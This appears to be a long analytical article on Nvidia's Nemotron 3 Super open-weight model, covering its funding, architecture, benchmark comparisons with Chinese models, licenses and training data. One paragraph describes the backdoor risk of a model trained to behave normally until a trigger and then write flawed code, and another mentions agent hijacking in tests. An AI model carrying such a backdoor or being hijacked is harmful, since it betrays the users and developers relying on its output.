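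The filing shows that Nvidia had committed about $26 billion to computing that it could use to train open models, among other things, but it does not give a budget for those models. The budget could be much lower if most of the computing goes to other projects. It could in principle be higher, because the $26 billion leaves out salaries, training data and the servers that Nvidia owns. Jon Keegan of Sherwood News wrote that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion "to train its own AI open-weight models", but the filing does not show that all of the money was for that purpose.

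Nvidia can easily afford a sum of this size. In fiscal 2026 it spent $18.5 billion on research and development, 43% more than the year before, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Spending on computing and infrastructure for research grew by 79%. The largest annual cloud payment, $6 billion, is about a third of fiscal 2026 research spending. It is also less than the $6.3 billion Nvidia spent on research in a single quarter a few months later, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). In fiscal 2026 the company also spent $40.4 billion buying back shares.

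The same accounts show that in November 2025 Nvidia agreed, subject to conditions, to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which releases no open models. This makes it hard to see the $26 billion as a bet on open models over closed ones.

The exact share going to open models may matter less to Nvidia's role as a counterweight, though, than the headlines suggest. Even a tenth of $26 billion would pay for several training runs like those of large closed models, which had cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Few of the other Western organizations releasing open weights could spend so much, and those that could, such as Google and Meta, were keeping their best models closed.

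### What Nvidia claimed and what others read into it

Nvidia's own explanations in March had little to do with national rivalry. Bryan Catanzaro, its vice president of applied deep learning research, told WIRED that Nvidia was an American company but had partners in many countries, so it gained from an ecosystem that was "diverse and strong everywhere". Kari Briski, the vice president of generative AI software, gave an engineering reason, saying that training large models strains Nvidia's computing, storage and networking systems and helps the company plan its future hardware. Catanzaro had made a similar point more strongly in his interview with Lambert, which Turing Post quoted. He said that Nemotron's first job was "to make it possible for NVIDIA to continue to exist as a company".

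The coalition's launch announcement does not mention China either. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke of a future for AI "shaped with the world and built for the world". The only patriotic remark came from Misha Laskin, the head of Reflection AI, who called openness and collaboration "deeply American values".

Nvidia did compare its models with Chinese ones. The technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) claimed that Nvidia's base model was significantly more accurate than similarly sized base models, including two from Chinese developers, GLM-4.5-Air from Z.ai and Ling-flash from the Ling team. The claim covered mid-sized models before post-training, and neither named model was from Qwen or DeepSeek.

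Nvidia came closer to the commentators' argument in July, when it and Microsoft led an open letter in favor of open-weight models. Fortune (2026) observed that the letter appealed to American competitiveness and avoided naming China or Moonshot. Its signatories argued that the world would judge American leadership by whether the country "builds a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector". Nvidia had good commercial reasons for leaving China out, since it was still trying to sell chips there and it benefits when people run Chinese models on its hardware.

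When The Decoder wrote of a "counterweight" in March, it mainly meant that open models that run best on Nvidia's chips would pull developers back to Nvidia. It had just described reports that DeepSeek was training on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which could draw developers away. The Decoder added that Nvidia could also give Western companies an alternative to Chinese models, provided that it could make truly competitive ones. Only this second goal matters for Western supply, because a model could keep developers on Nvidia's hardware without replacing any Chinese models. Nor would replacing Chinese models necessarily help Nvidia much, since the Western model that did so might run equally well on any chip.

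Keegan pointed out that Nvidia's own large models could put it in direct competition with some of its biggest customers. This is a reason to doubt how far Nvidia will go, since a model good enough to compete with the best Chinese ones may also take business from American companies that buy its chips.

Lambert admired Super but put his hope in a range of organizations rather than a single large rival to the Chinese labs. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#20)*, included Super among their picks for the month and praised Nvidia for releasing the vast majority of the data, but they described March as "an otherwise quiet month at the top end of open models". They were encouraged by the number of organizations in their list, including Mistral, Sarvam and the Canadian company Cohere, and by the variety of cheap, specialized models these organizations were making to complement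 the strongest closed ones.

Earlier that month, Lambert had been less optimistic about who would pay for open models. He argued in *Interconnects* that most companies build them out of "hope, principle, or generosity" and that very few have a real monetary reason to. He considered Nvidia an exception, which makes it a more plausible long-term supplier than a company that gives models away mainly for attention.

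### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the commentary amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. The West has few suppliers of strong open-weight models.
2. Dependence on Chinese models is harmful.
3. Nvidia can make models as good as the Chinese ones.
4. Users will switch to them.
5. Nvidia will keep releasing them.

Calling Nvidia a counterweight assumes that Western open-weight models are scarce, that depending on Chinese ones is harmful, and that Nvidia's models are as good as the Chinese ones, are used, and will keep being supported. The argument fails if any of these assumptions is false, but each can be true to a degree. For example, a bank that refuses to use Qwen might still accept a slightly worse model.

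Western suppliers were scarce in March 2026, at least for large models. Chinese supply also depended heavily on one team, Qwen, and recent departures from that team gave users a reason to want a second source regardless of their views on China.

In March, the evidence on quality was incomplete. Super had not caught up with a Qwen model of its own size, and Ultra, the model meant to compete with the largest Chinese ones, had not been released.

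Developers who rent models through a marketplace can easily switch from Chinese models to Nvidia's, while researchers who have built their tools and experiments around Qwen have more to redo. Large Western companies made little use of Chinese models, so for them a good Nvidia model would compete mainly with those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is some tension in the counterweight argument, because the companies most worried about Chinese models were already avoiding them, and the people who used them most had usually decided they could live with the risks. Nvidia could give the worried companies an open-weight option they had lacked, which would be valuable even if Chinese download counts did not fall. Existing users of Chinese models would probably switch only for something better or cheaper, not just because it was American.

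Nvidia's cloud agreements extend into the next decade, but it may use the computing for something other than open models. Meta has grown more cautious about open releases, and Nvidia could do the same.

### Is it harmful to depend on Chinese models?

The security argument treats several different risks as one. Sending text to DeepSeek's own app or online service is a real concern for a law firm or a government office, but not if they run the weights on their own machines. A Chinese company cannot recall those weights, but it can stop releasing new models. A business with products built around Qwen would then have to keep using an aging model or switch to another model family.

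The remaining risk is that a developer could train a model to act normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation and then, for example, write code with a hidden flaw. Willison thought this backdoor risk explained the corporate refusals that Lambert had described. The risk exists whether or not anyone has found a backdoor, and it applies to every model with secret training data, including gpt-oss. Buyers may reasonably trust OpenAI more than a company subject to Chinese law, but they are judging the supplier, since they cannot inspect either company's data. A company that cares about this risk should prefer models with published data, which gives Nvidia's releases an advantage over most other American models as well as most Chinese ones.

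The evidence for ordinary security weaknesses is stronger, especially the hijacking of DeepSeek-based agents in CAISI's tests. It is less clear that the agents were vulnerable because the model is Chinese. Developers can train models to resist such attacks, and the later results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 suggest that some Chinese labs are improving. The DeepSeek tests did not include Nemotron, so they don't show whether switching to Nvidia would make an agent safer.

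Censorship is easier to demonstrate, and CAISI measured it in both DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. The usual reply is that most business uses never touch on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and that anyone with the weights can retrain a model to answer differently. That is a fair reply for a company that uses Qwen to sort invoices, but less so for schools, news services or search tools, whose users may not know which model is answering them. Retraining also takes effort, and developers can fix only the slant they notice. Because most new derivative models were now based on Chinese ones, a slant in a few original models could reach many products whose makers never chose it.

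A broader argument is that reliance on Chinese open models could help China lead in AI research. Academics and small companies can study and modify only the models they can download. If those are Chinese, the shared software, experiments and published improvements will tend to fit Chinese models best, and Chinese labs will find it easiest to adopt that work. The July letter's signatories made a more general version of this argument, tying American leadership to the spread of an open ecosystem.

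But American companies can read Chinese papers and examine Chinese weights as freely as anyone else, just as Chinese labs learned from Llama. The best American closed models were also still ahead, so the United States had lost its lead in public research more clearly than in AI as a whole. Whether that loss is harmful depends largely on whether public research continues to contribute to the strongest systems. If the leading labs can keep improving their models mainly through private work, American capability may suffer little, but universities and startups would still be worse off because they have no access to that work.

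The last argument is about chips. Developers tend to adapt their models and software to the hardware they use, which makes that hardware the easiest choice for later developers. The Decoder repeated a report that DeepSeek had trained a new model only on Huawei's chips, and suggested that companies and researchers might follow, especially in China. Nvidia warned investors in its annual report that open-source models running on competitors' platforms could reduce demand for its products.

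The evidence for a rapid shift was weak in March. According to other reports, DeepSeek was still training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and an earlier attempt to train on Huawei's had failed because of unstable performance and immature software. Developers can also train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's, though adapting it may take some work. A successful model trained on Huawei's chips would therefore be a good advertisement for Huawei, but it wouldn't force the model's users to buy Huawei's hardware.

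Trade policy was affecting Nvidia's sales in China more directly than any model could. Its revenue from customers headquartered in China fell from $8.1 billion in the quarter ending October 2024 to $3.0 billion a year later. In February 2026 the American government let Nvidia ship small amounts of its H200 chip to particular Chinese customers, but the company did not know whether China would admit the chips, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no data center computing revenue from China. The Decoder reported that Chinese companies were eager to buy but that their government wanted to avoid becoming dependent on American chips again.

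A better Nemotron would not remove those obstacles. It could do more in other countries, where customers can choose freely between suppliers and might adopt Chinese chips along with Chinese models. Even there, a shift to Huawei would hurt Nvidia first. It would harm the West more broadly only if the money or influence Nvidia lost helped China build better chips and AI systems, or if other countries came to depend on China for both.

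## How does Nemotron 3 Super work, and how did it compare with Chinese models?

Nemotron 3 Super was fast for its size and handled very long texts well, but it was less capable overall than the best Chinese open-weight models. It was fast because its design stores less information about earlier text, moves less data between chips and calculates with numbers that take up fewer bits. Several parts of that design work best on Nvidia's newest chips.

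### A running summary in place of a growing memory

A language model is a stack of layers, and Super has 88. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which each layer revises in turn, and it predicts the next token from the final list. Raschka, in *Nemotron 3 Super Throughput Notes*, counts 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers, which both carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and 40 mixture-of-experts layers, which process each token separately.

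Most language models rely on attention alone to connect tokens. An attention layer keeps a record of every token so far and compares each new token with all of them, which lets the model look up an earlier word exactly. But these records, called the KV cache, take up more space as the text gets longer, and searching them takes more work.

A Mamba-2 layer keeps a summary of fixed size instead. At each token it updates the summary h by the rule

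h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

where x_t is the new input, A_t determines how much of the old summary survives, and B_t determines how the layer writes in the new input. The summary takes no more memory after a million tokens than after ten. The drawback is that it blurs details, so a Mamba-2 layer may lose a name that appeared once, hundreds of pages earlier. Nvidia kept the eight attention layers for that kind of lookup.

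The Mamba-2 layers save a lot of memory on long texts. By Raschka's calculation, the eight attention layers together add 8 KiB to the cache for each token, or about 8 gigabytes (GB) for a text of a million tokens. If the 40 Mamba-2 layers were attention layers of the same kind, the cache would take about 49 GB for each user with a text that long. Instead, their 40 summaries take about 84 megabytes in total at 16 bits per number, whatever the text's length.

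A rounding error in a running summary carries over from one token to all the later ones. When Nvidia stored an early version's summaries in 16 bits instead of 32, the model's answers to a set of coding problems became 37% longer, though no less accurate. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, attributes the extra length to rounding errors that build up in the same direction. Nvidia fixed this by rounding up or down at random, so that the errors tend to cancel. Its newest generation of chips, Blackwell, has a built-in instruction for random rounding.

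Alibaba had also chosen a hybrid design. Its Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 48 layers, with three fixed-size-memory layers for every attention layer, according to immers.cloud's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*. The hybrid design therefore did not in itself give Nvidia an advantage over its closest Chinese competitor, though Super used attention more sparingly.

### More experts for the same cost

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks the sub-networks, or experts, that will process each token. On a large server the experts sit on different chips, so the list of numbers representing the token has to be sent to the chosen experts and back. The chips also have to fetch each expert's weights from memory. Nvidia found that this traffic often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Both kinds of traffic grow in proportion to the length of the list.

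Nvidia's solution, LatentMoE, shortens the list before sending it:

1. The router examines all 4,096 numbers and chooses 22 of the layer's 512 experts.
2. A learned matrix compresses the token to 1,024 numbers.
3. The chosen experts work on the compressed token.
4. Another matrix expands their combined output to 4,096 numbers.

One larger expert, which every token uses, works at full length throughout.

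Compressing the token to a quarter of its length cuts the traffic for each expert to a quarter. Nvidia used the saving to quadruple both the number of experts, to 512, and the number used per token, to 22. An ordinary layer that takes about the same resources to run would have 128 experts and use five or six per token. The larger numbers raise the possible combinations of experts from about 5 billion (choosing 6 from 128) to more than 10^38, so the model can match its processing much more closely to each token.

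The compression has a limit, because quality collapses if the list becomes too short to hold what the experts need. *LatentMoE* (2026), Nvidia's separate paper, reports that the design consistently balanced accuracy and compute better than standard experts in experiments with models of up to 95 billion parameters.

### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally runs through all its layers to produce a single token, but it can check several proposed tokens in one run. Super has a small extra component, trained to predict more than one token ahead, that drafts a few tokens. The full model then checks them together and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. This saves time without lowering quality, since the user sees only tokens the full model has accepted. Nvidia also found that training the model to predict several tokens ahead improved its accuracy.

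In Nvidia's tests with drafts of seven tokens, Super accepted an average of 3.45 tokens per check, compared with 3.33 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and 2.70 for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-Next did better than Super on code, which makes up much of the text agents generate, by 4.32 to 3.78.

### Pretraining in four bits

Nvidia pretrained most of Super in NVFP4, a 4-bit number format, whereas developers commonly use 16-bit numbers. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, which is too few for weights that vary widely in size. NVFP4 therefore divides the numbers into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so the same 16 values can represent tiny numbers in one block and larger ones in another. Blackwell chips calculate in this format directly, which saves time and memory. Nvidia kept the more sensitive parts at higher precision, including the attention layers and the final 15% of the network.

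Nvidia pretrained the model on 25 trillion tokens, choosing the first 20 trillion mainly for variety and the last 5 trillion mainly for quality, with more weight on sources such as Wikipedia. According to Nvidia's model card, the training data contains about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the model presumably saw some of it more than once. A short extra phase of 51 billion tokens trained the model to handle texts of up to a million tokens.

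Training makes many small adjustments to a model's weights, and at low precision some of these were too small for the format and became zero. By the end, this was happening to about 7% of the parameters. To find out whether it mattered, Nvidia switched the model to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens and continued for another 1.6 trillion. The model's predictions of its training text improved, but its benchmark scores did not, so Nvidia stayed with 4 bits. This is good evidence that Nvidia gained nothing by switching late, but weaker evidence of how well the model would have done with higher precision from the start.

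After pretraining, Nvidia focused on training Super to work as an agent. It fine-tuned the model on more than 7 million examples, many generated by other companies' models. The examples included 279,116 simulated customer-service conversations, across 838 subject areas, in which the model had to use software tools. The smaller Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on 15,588 such conversations in five areas. Nvidia also trained Super on recordings it made of other models working in command-line coding programs.

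Nvidia then trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Nvidia's developer blog, the model made more than 1.2 million attempts in 21 environments, ranging from mathematics to tool use. Nvidia trained on all the environments together because training on one at a time badly damaged the model's performance on other tasks.

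### How many parameters, and how much memory?

Nemotron 3 Super has 120.6 billion parameters, of which 12.7 billion are active for each token, according to its technical report. Press reports in March, including The Decoder's, put the total at 128 billion, but calculating it from the model's published dimensions confirms the smaller figure.

Each expert consists of two matrices of 1,024 by 2,688 numbers, about 5.5 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 40 layers, the experts hold 112.7 billion parameters. If the total is 120.6 billion, the rest of the model has 7.9 billion, and nearly all of that works on every token. Only 22 of every 512 experts do, which adds 4.8 billion. The sum is 12.7 billion, the same as Nvidia's figure. If the total were 128 billion, the active count would be about 20 billion. (In December 2025 Nvidia had planned a model of about 100 billion parameters, so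 the 128 billion does not come from that plan either.)

The total number of parameters determines how much memory the weights need. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 120 billion parameters take about 240 GB, and at four bits they take 60 GB. Nvidia's 4-bit version keeps some layers at 8 or 16 bits, so it would take about 72 GB at the company's target average of 4.75 bits. For the 16-bit version, Nvidia's model card lists a minimum of eight H100 chips with 80 GB each. Their combined 640 GB is far more than the weights fill, but the machine also needs room for its users' caches.

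All of Super's weights have to be in memory because the router may pick any expert for the next token. But each token uses only about a tenth of the weights, which cuts the arithmetic by about 90%. When a 4-bit version serves one user, the chips read roughly 6 GB of weights per token instead of 60 GB. So Super needs as much memory as a 120-billion-parameter model, but its speed can be closer to that of a 12-billion-parameter one.

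Its two closest competitors need about the same amount of memory for their weights:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6 billion | 12.7 billion | 241 GB | 60 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 234 GB | 58 GB |

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights at 4.25 bits each. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a file size of about 65 GB, so the model fits on one 80 GB chip.

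Super was the fastest of these models in tests, even though it has the most active parameters and gpt-oss-120b has the fewest. Active parameters measure the arithmetic a model does, but its speed also depends on the cache, the traffic between chips and the number of tokens it can produce in each run. Nvidia designed Super to improve all three.

### The results

The table compares Super with these two models and with the two leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Throughput means tokens per second per chip, with gpt-oss-120b set to 1.

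| Model | Total parameters | Intelligence Index | PinchBench, best run | RULER at 1 million tokens | Throughput, long answers | Throughput, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 121 billion | 36 | 85.6% | 91.6% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 42 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 33 | – | 22.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 50 | 84.1% | text too long | – | – |
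| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 47 | 84.8% | text too long | – | – |

Different organizations ran these tests, under different conditions:

- **Intelligence Index:** Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a test of the 16-bit version in its highest reasoning mode. Nvidia had given the tester access before the launch. The scores for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 come from *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article by DeepLearning.AI.
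- **PinchBench:** Kilo, a company that sells coding tools, created this test of 23 office and programming tasks and ran Super through it three times. The model controls OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a computer. *Open-Source Speed Demon* gives the Chinese models' scores.
- **RULER:** Nvidia developed this test of memory for long texts and ran Super on 100 examples of each task. For competitors it used officially published scores where it could.
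- **Throughput, long answers:** Nvidia gave each model 8,000 tokens and had it write 64,000, on B200 chips from the Blackwell generation. It ran Super and gpt-oss-120b at four bits and Qwen at 16.
- **Throughput, long documents:** Artificial Analysis used 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, also on B200 chips and at the same precisions. It turned off multi-token prediction.

These index scores all predate a revision of the index, after which Artificial Analysis' page on GLM-5 estimated that model's score at 28.

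Super trailed Qwen3.5-122B by six points on the index. Qwen also scored higher on 18 of the 25 tests for which Nvidia's technical report gives both models' results, counting the parts of one test separately. Some of the differences were tiny, but Qwen led by 87% to 79% on the science questions in GPQA and by 66% to 60% on the software bugs in SWE-bench. Super was slightly ahead in competition mathematics and on one set of programming problems.

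Super was much better at agent work than Nvidia's earlier models, but Qwen was usually better still. On a test in which the model acts as a telephone company's support agent, Qwen scored 95% and Super 64%. Design for Online's *NVIDIA* and *Qwen* pages, which republish Artificial Analysis' data, also show Qwen much further ahead on the agent tests (62 to 48) than on the coding ones (35 to 31). These scores do not support the idea that Nvidia traded some general knowledge for a better agent.

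On RULER at a million tokens, Super scored far higher than gpt-oss-120b, but Qwen did just as well as Super. A company that needs an American model for very long documents would still have good reason to choose Super. Qwen was built for about 262,000 tokens and reaches a million only with an extension technique, according to Microsoft's *FW Qwen3.5 122B A10B*. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 cannot take in that much text, since Artificial Analysis lists their limits as 200,000 and 256,000 tokens. RULER mostly tests whether a model can find information. On AA-LCR, which requires reasoning about long documents, Qwen scored 67% and Super 58%.

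### How much faster was it?

Nvidia advertised Super as having up to 7.5 times the throughput of Qwen3.5-122B. As Raschka points out, much of that came from running Super at four bits and Qwen at 16. Nvidia's chart shows that Super was about twice as fast as Qwen when both ran at 16 bits. The model's design and the software that ran it therefore account for roughly a factor of two, and the four-bit numbers account for the remaining factor of nearly four.

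Qwen's users can also benefit from shorter numbers. In June Nvidia released a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B that needs about a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit one. It scored 86.8% on GPQA, against 87.4% for an 8-bit version. Nvidia trained Super in four bits from the beginning, which might have preserved more of its accuracy, but the Qwen results suggest that a model can lose very little accuracy when converted after training. A company choosing between Super and Qwen would probably run both at four bits and see a difference much closer to two than to seven.

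The difference could be smaller than that. In Artificial Analysis' test, which used long inputs and short answers, the 4-bit Super was only about 1.7 times as fast as the 16-bit Qwen. A 4-bit Qwen might well have matched it. The test was somewhat unfavorable to Super, because it left out multi-token prediction and barely tested the model's speed in writing long answers. Still, common uses such as reviewing contracts and searching a large codebase also involve long inputs and short answers.

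Super was also wordy, writing 110 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, about 40% more than gpt-oss-120b. If it produces tokens only 11% faster, as in Artificial Analysis' test, it needs about a quarter more chip time than gpt-oss-120b to finish the same work. With the 2.2-fold speed advantage Nvidia measured on long answers, it would finish well ahead. Buyers would have to test it on their own work to know which result applies.

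Customers who rent a model care more about how quickly their own answers arrive. *Open-Source Speed Demon* gives 442 tokens per second for Super and 278 for gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis lists GLM-5 at 57 and Kimi K2.5 at 39, but both would be expected to run slower because they have roughly three times as many active parameters as Super. These speeds depend heavily on the host's chips and on how many customers share them. A later Artificial Analysis listing puts Super at only 187 tokens per second.

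The speed also depends on recent Nvidia hardware. The previous generation, Hopper, does not calculate in the 4-bit NVFP4 format, so Nvidia released an 8-bit version of the model for it. On its developer blog, Nvidia claims a fourfold speedup from NVFP4, but it compares a B200 with an H100, a Hopper chip, so part of that gain comes from the newer chip.

### Why did Super lead on PinchBench?

Kilo's *PinchBench v2* reports that Jensen Huang showed Super's PinchBench result in a keynote. Based on that result, Nvidia called Super the best open model in its class on its developer blog. The result is weak evidence that Super was better than the Chinese models.

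Super led Qwen3.5-122B by only 1.1 percentage points, which is about a quarter of one task in a test of 23. Kilo's setup made a larger difference, as Super averaged 84.7% when Kilo ran it directly and 79.4% through an intermediary program that limited its reasoning.

Super looks better when models are compared by their average scores. OpenClaw Report, an anonymous website, listed Super first in March with an average of 84.7%, ahead of Kimi K2.5 at 80.1%. So Super may have been more consistent than its competitors, which matters for an agent that runs unattended. But the same list put Super ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were far stronger by most other measures, so the test is probably too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

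Super scored 100% in all three PinchBench runs on creating a project's folders, replacing text in files, adding a calendar event and looking up a stock price. Many models can do these tasks, so they reveal little about what else a trillion-parameter model can do. Nvidia had also trained Super extensively on using tools and command lines, which is good preparation for this kind of work. That is a legitimate way to build a useful product. For a company that wants to automate routine chores cheaply, PinchBench may be a better guide than an index with many graduate-level science questions.

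The first version of the test also had faults. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* acknowledges that one task was nearly impossible and that grading sometimes began before the record of the agent's work was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. It is unclear whether either problem affected Super's rank. The second version has 148 tasks. Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, a later ranking on the first version's 23 tasks, did not place Super among the top 20 models by average score, but GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 were not among them either.

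### Did it fill the gap?

Users willing to run any model could get a better one of the same size from Alibaba, or much better ones from Z.ai and Moonshot if they had the hardware. GLM-5 led Super by 14 points on the index, more than four times Super's lead over gpt-oss-120b. Nvidia's claim about its base model was correct for the Chinese models it chose for comparison. Super's base model scored 85% on a set of mathematics problems, against 50% for GLM-4.5-Air and 64% for Ling-flash, but GLM-4.5 was almost eight months old by then.

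Part of the 14-point gap is due to size. GLM-5 has six times as many parameters as Super, and Kimi K2.5 has eight times as many. Their weights take about 370 and 500 GB even at four bits, while Super fits in 72 GB. Nvidia's larger Ultra scored 47.7 when it was released in June, but Kimi K2.6 had already reached 53.9, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). But size does not explain the six-point gap between Super and Qwen3.5-122B, which has about the same number of total parameters and fewer active ones.

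Companies that had ruled out Chinese models gained more. Their main alternative at this size was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Super was only three points better on the index, but it fixed 60% of the SWE-bench bugs, compared with 42% for gpt-oss-120b, and could work with far longer texts. OpenAI's model scored higher on competition programming, by 88% to 81%, and did much better on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult chat requests. A bank that wanted to run a coding agent on its own servers without a Chinese model had a clearly better choice after March 11 than before.

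## How open is Nemotron, and how far does it rely on Chinese models?

Nvidia published far more of Nemotron 3 Super than Chinese labs usually publish of their models, including most of the training data. According to Nvidia's disclosures, models from five Chinese companies wrote, filtered or graded much of that data. Nvidia therefore depended on Chinese models to build Super, though other companies can run it without them.

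### What Nvidia released and what it held back

The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, and the model card describe these releases:

- the finished model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per number, and the base model
- a separate model with 235 billion parameters that graded Super's answers during reinforcement learning
- most of the pretraining text and fine-tuning examples
- most of the 21 environments for reinforcement learning
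- the training recipe, and software for repeating most of the benchmark tests

An Nvidia engineer quoted by VentureBeat put the released data at 10 trillion tokens. The model card lists a total of 15.6 trillion, so outsiders can get about two thirds of the data if both figures are based on the same way of counting tokens. Anyone can download a sample of the code, mathematics and multilingual data, but users need Nvidia's approval for the rest.

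Nvidia lists 14 datasets that it kept private. Five came from third parties, including programming problems from the recruitment site HackerRank. The other nine, its own, include puzzles, long-document tasks and software repairs for reinforcement learning. Nvidia also released only one version of the base model, an average of several that it saved late in training. Olmo 3, by contrast, has intermediate versions available, which researchers can use to study when a model acquires a skill.

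| | Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Nemotron 3 Super | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Most | All |
| Training recipe | Described in papers | Published | Published |
| Intermediate versions | No | No | Yes |

*Open-Source Speed Demon* called Super "fully open", which is slightly too generous. Nvidia argues on its open-source website that a model people cannot reproduce is "just a licensed black box", and nobody could reproduce Super exactly without the private datasets. Few could afford to try, since Nvidia used thousands of chips for the reinforcement learning alone.

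For most users, the practical benefit of the published data is being able to inspect it. For example, the model card lists SWE-bench Verified among the training datasets, and Nvidia's 60% score for Super on software bugs comes from the same benchmark. Nvidia does not explain in the card how it used the dataset. It may only have checked other data against the benchmark, but the score deserves some caution until the company explains. Qwen users cannot make the same check because Alibaba publishes no comparable list.

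### Three licenses in five months

Super came out under the Nvidia Open Model License, according to VentureBeat. The license, which Nvidia (2025) last revised in October, allowed people to use, change and sell the model. They could lose these rights in two ways, one of which was to remove or weaken a safety guardrail without adding a "substantially similar" one. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so a company might have broken this rule without knowing it.

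The other was to sue over a claim that the model infringed a patent or copyright. This applied to lawsuits against "any entity", though VentureBeat and *Open-Source Speed Demon* described it as a rule about suing Nvidia. A publisher that used Super and sued a cloud company for hosting it would also have lost its license. Nvidia could also change the terms to comply with new laws, and users would then have to accept the changes or stop using the model.

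Users complained about the restrictions, and Nvidia switched licenses shortly after the release, according to MindStudio's *Nemotron 3 Super 120B*. The replacement was the Nemotron Open Model License, which Nvidia (2025) had written in December. It is irrevocable and has no guardrail rule, though the model card still advises against removing guardrails without a similar replacement. The new license keeps the rule on lawsuits and extends it to claims that the model's output infringes a patent or copyright.

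In May the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced that Nvidia would use a third license, OpenMDW-1.1, for future Nemotron models. Nvidia (2026) released a small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, under that license in August. It is unclear which license now applies to Super, because Nvidia's website lists the whole Nemotron 3 family under OpenMDW-1.1 but Super's model card lists the Nemotron license.

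OpenMDW-1.1 lets people use everything in a release "without restriction" if they pass on the license and any copyright notices. It ends the rights of anyone who sues over patents or copyright, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them. The Nemotron license has no such exception. The table compares Nvidia's three licenses with Apache 2.0, which Qwen3 uses, and MIT, which R1 uses.

| License | Weakening guardrails | Suing over patents | Suing over copyright | Can the maker change the terms? |
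|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Open Model | Ends all rights | Ends all rights | Ends all rights | Yes, to comply with laws |
| Nemotron Open Model | No effect | Ends all rights | Ends all rights | No |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | No effect | Ends all rights, unless sued first | Ends all rights, unless sued first | No |
| Apache 2.0 | No effect | Ends patent rights | No effect | No |
| MIT | No effect | No effect | No effect | No |

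In March, then, a corporate lawyer had more to worry about with Nvidia's model than with Qwen3 or R1. By summer the difference mattered mainly to companies that might sue over AI and copyright, such as publishers. OpenMDW-1.1 also has an advantage over older software licenses like MIT and Apache, which may not clearly cover weights and data and generally don't mention a model's output (Dolan 2026, *For Approval*).

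Dolan, an executive at the Linux Foundation, asked the Open Source Initiative to approve the license. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, objected that the rule on lawsuits would also cover third-party software in a release, even if its authors had chosen the MIT license. A defender of the rule, also in *For Approval*, replied that it affects only someone who challenges a model as unlawful while continuing to use it. That reply defends the rule well for the model itself, but less well for software that the model's maker did not write.

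### Chinese models as teachers and judges

Nvidia names the models that generated its synthetic data, meaning training text produced by other models. In the datasets whose size it gives, Chinese models generated or helped generate about 930 billion tokens, roughly 6% of all the training data and nearly 60% of the synthetic text with a stated size. Microsoft's phi-4 generated most of the rest of that text. The Chinese total is probably higher, because Nvidia does not give a size for many of the datasets.

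Most of the 930 billion tokens come from web pages that a small Qwen model rewrote or translated, so the underlying content came from the original pages. Chinese models mattered more in post-training, where Super was trained on records of them performing tasks. The table lists the main examples.

| Material | Chinese models involved | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten and translated web pages | Qwen3-30B, partly alongside a Mistral model | 806 billion tokens |
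| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-R1 | 40 billion tokens |
| General tool use | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 | 1.5 million recordings |
| Financial questions | Two Qwen3 models, which selected answers by gpt-oss-120b | 366,243 questions |
| Customer service | Several Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, with gpt-oss-120b | 279,116 conversations |
| Command-line work | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84,864 examples |
| Coding agents | Qwen3-Coder-480B, MiniMax M2.5 | about 28,000 tasks |

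Moonshot's Kimi K2 also helped to refresh the training examples in subjects such as mathematics and science.

Nvidia also used an Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, as the basis for the judge that graded Super's answers during reinforcement learning. It trained the model further on people's preferences between answers and gave it written principles on matters such as safety. Nvidia therefore had considerable control over what the judge rewarded, but it started from the standards for a good answer that Qwen had learned in Alibaba's training.

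Nvidia also used Western models, especially gpt-oss-120b, which it used to write or check data for many tasks. It used Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 only to write prompts for one dataset. Makers of closed models generally forbid customers to train competing models on their output, while the licenses of the Chinese models allowed it. The leading American labs probably made Nvidia more reliant on Chinese models by keeping their own closed.

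### Does this make Nemotron less independent?

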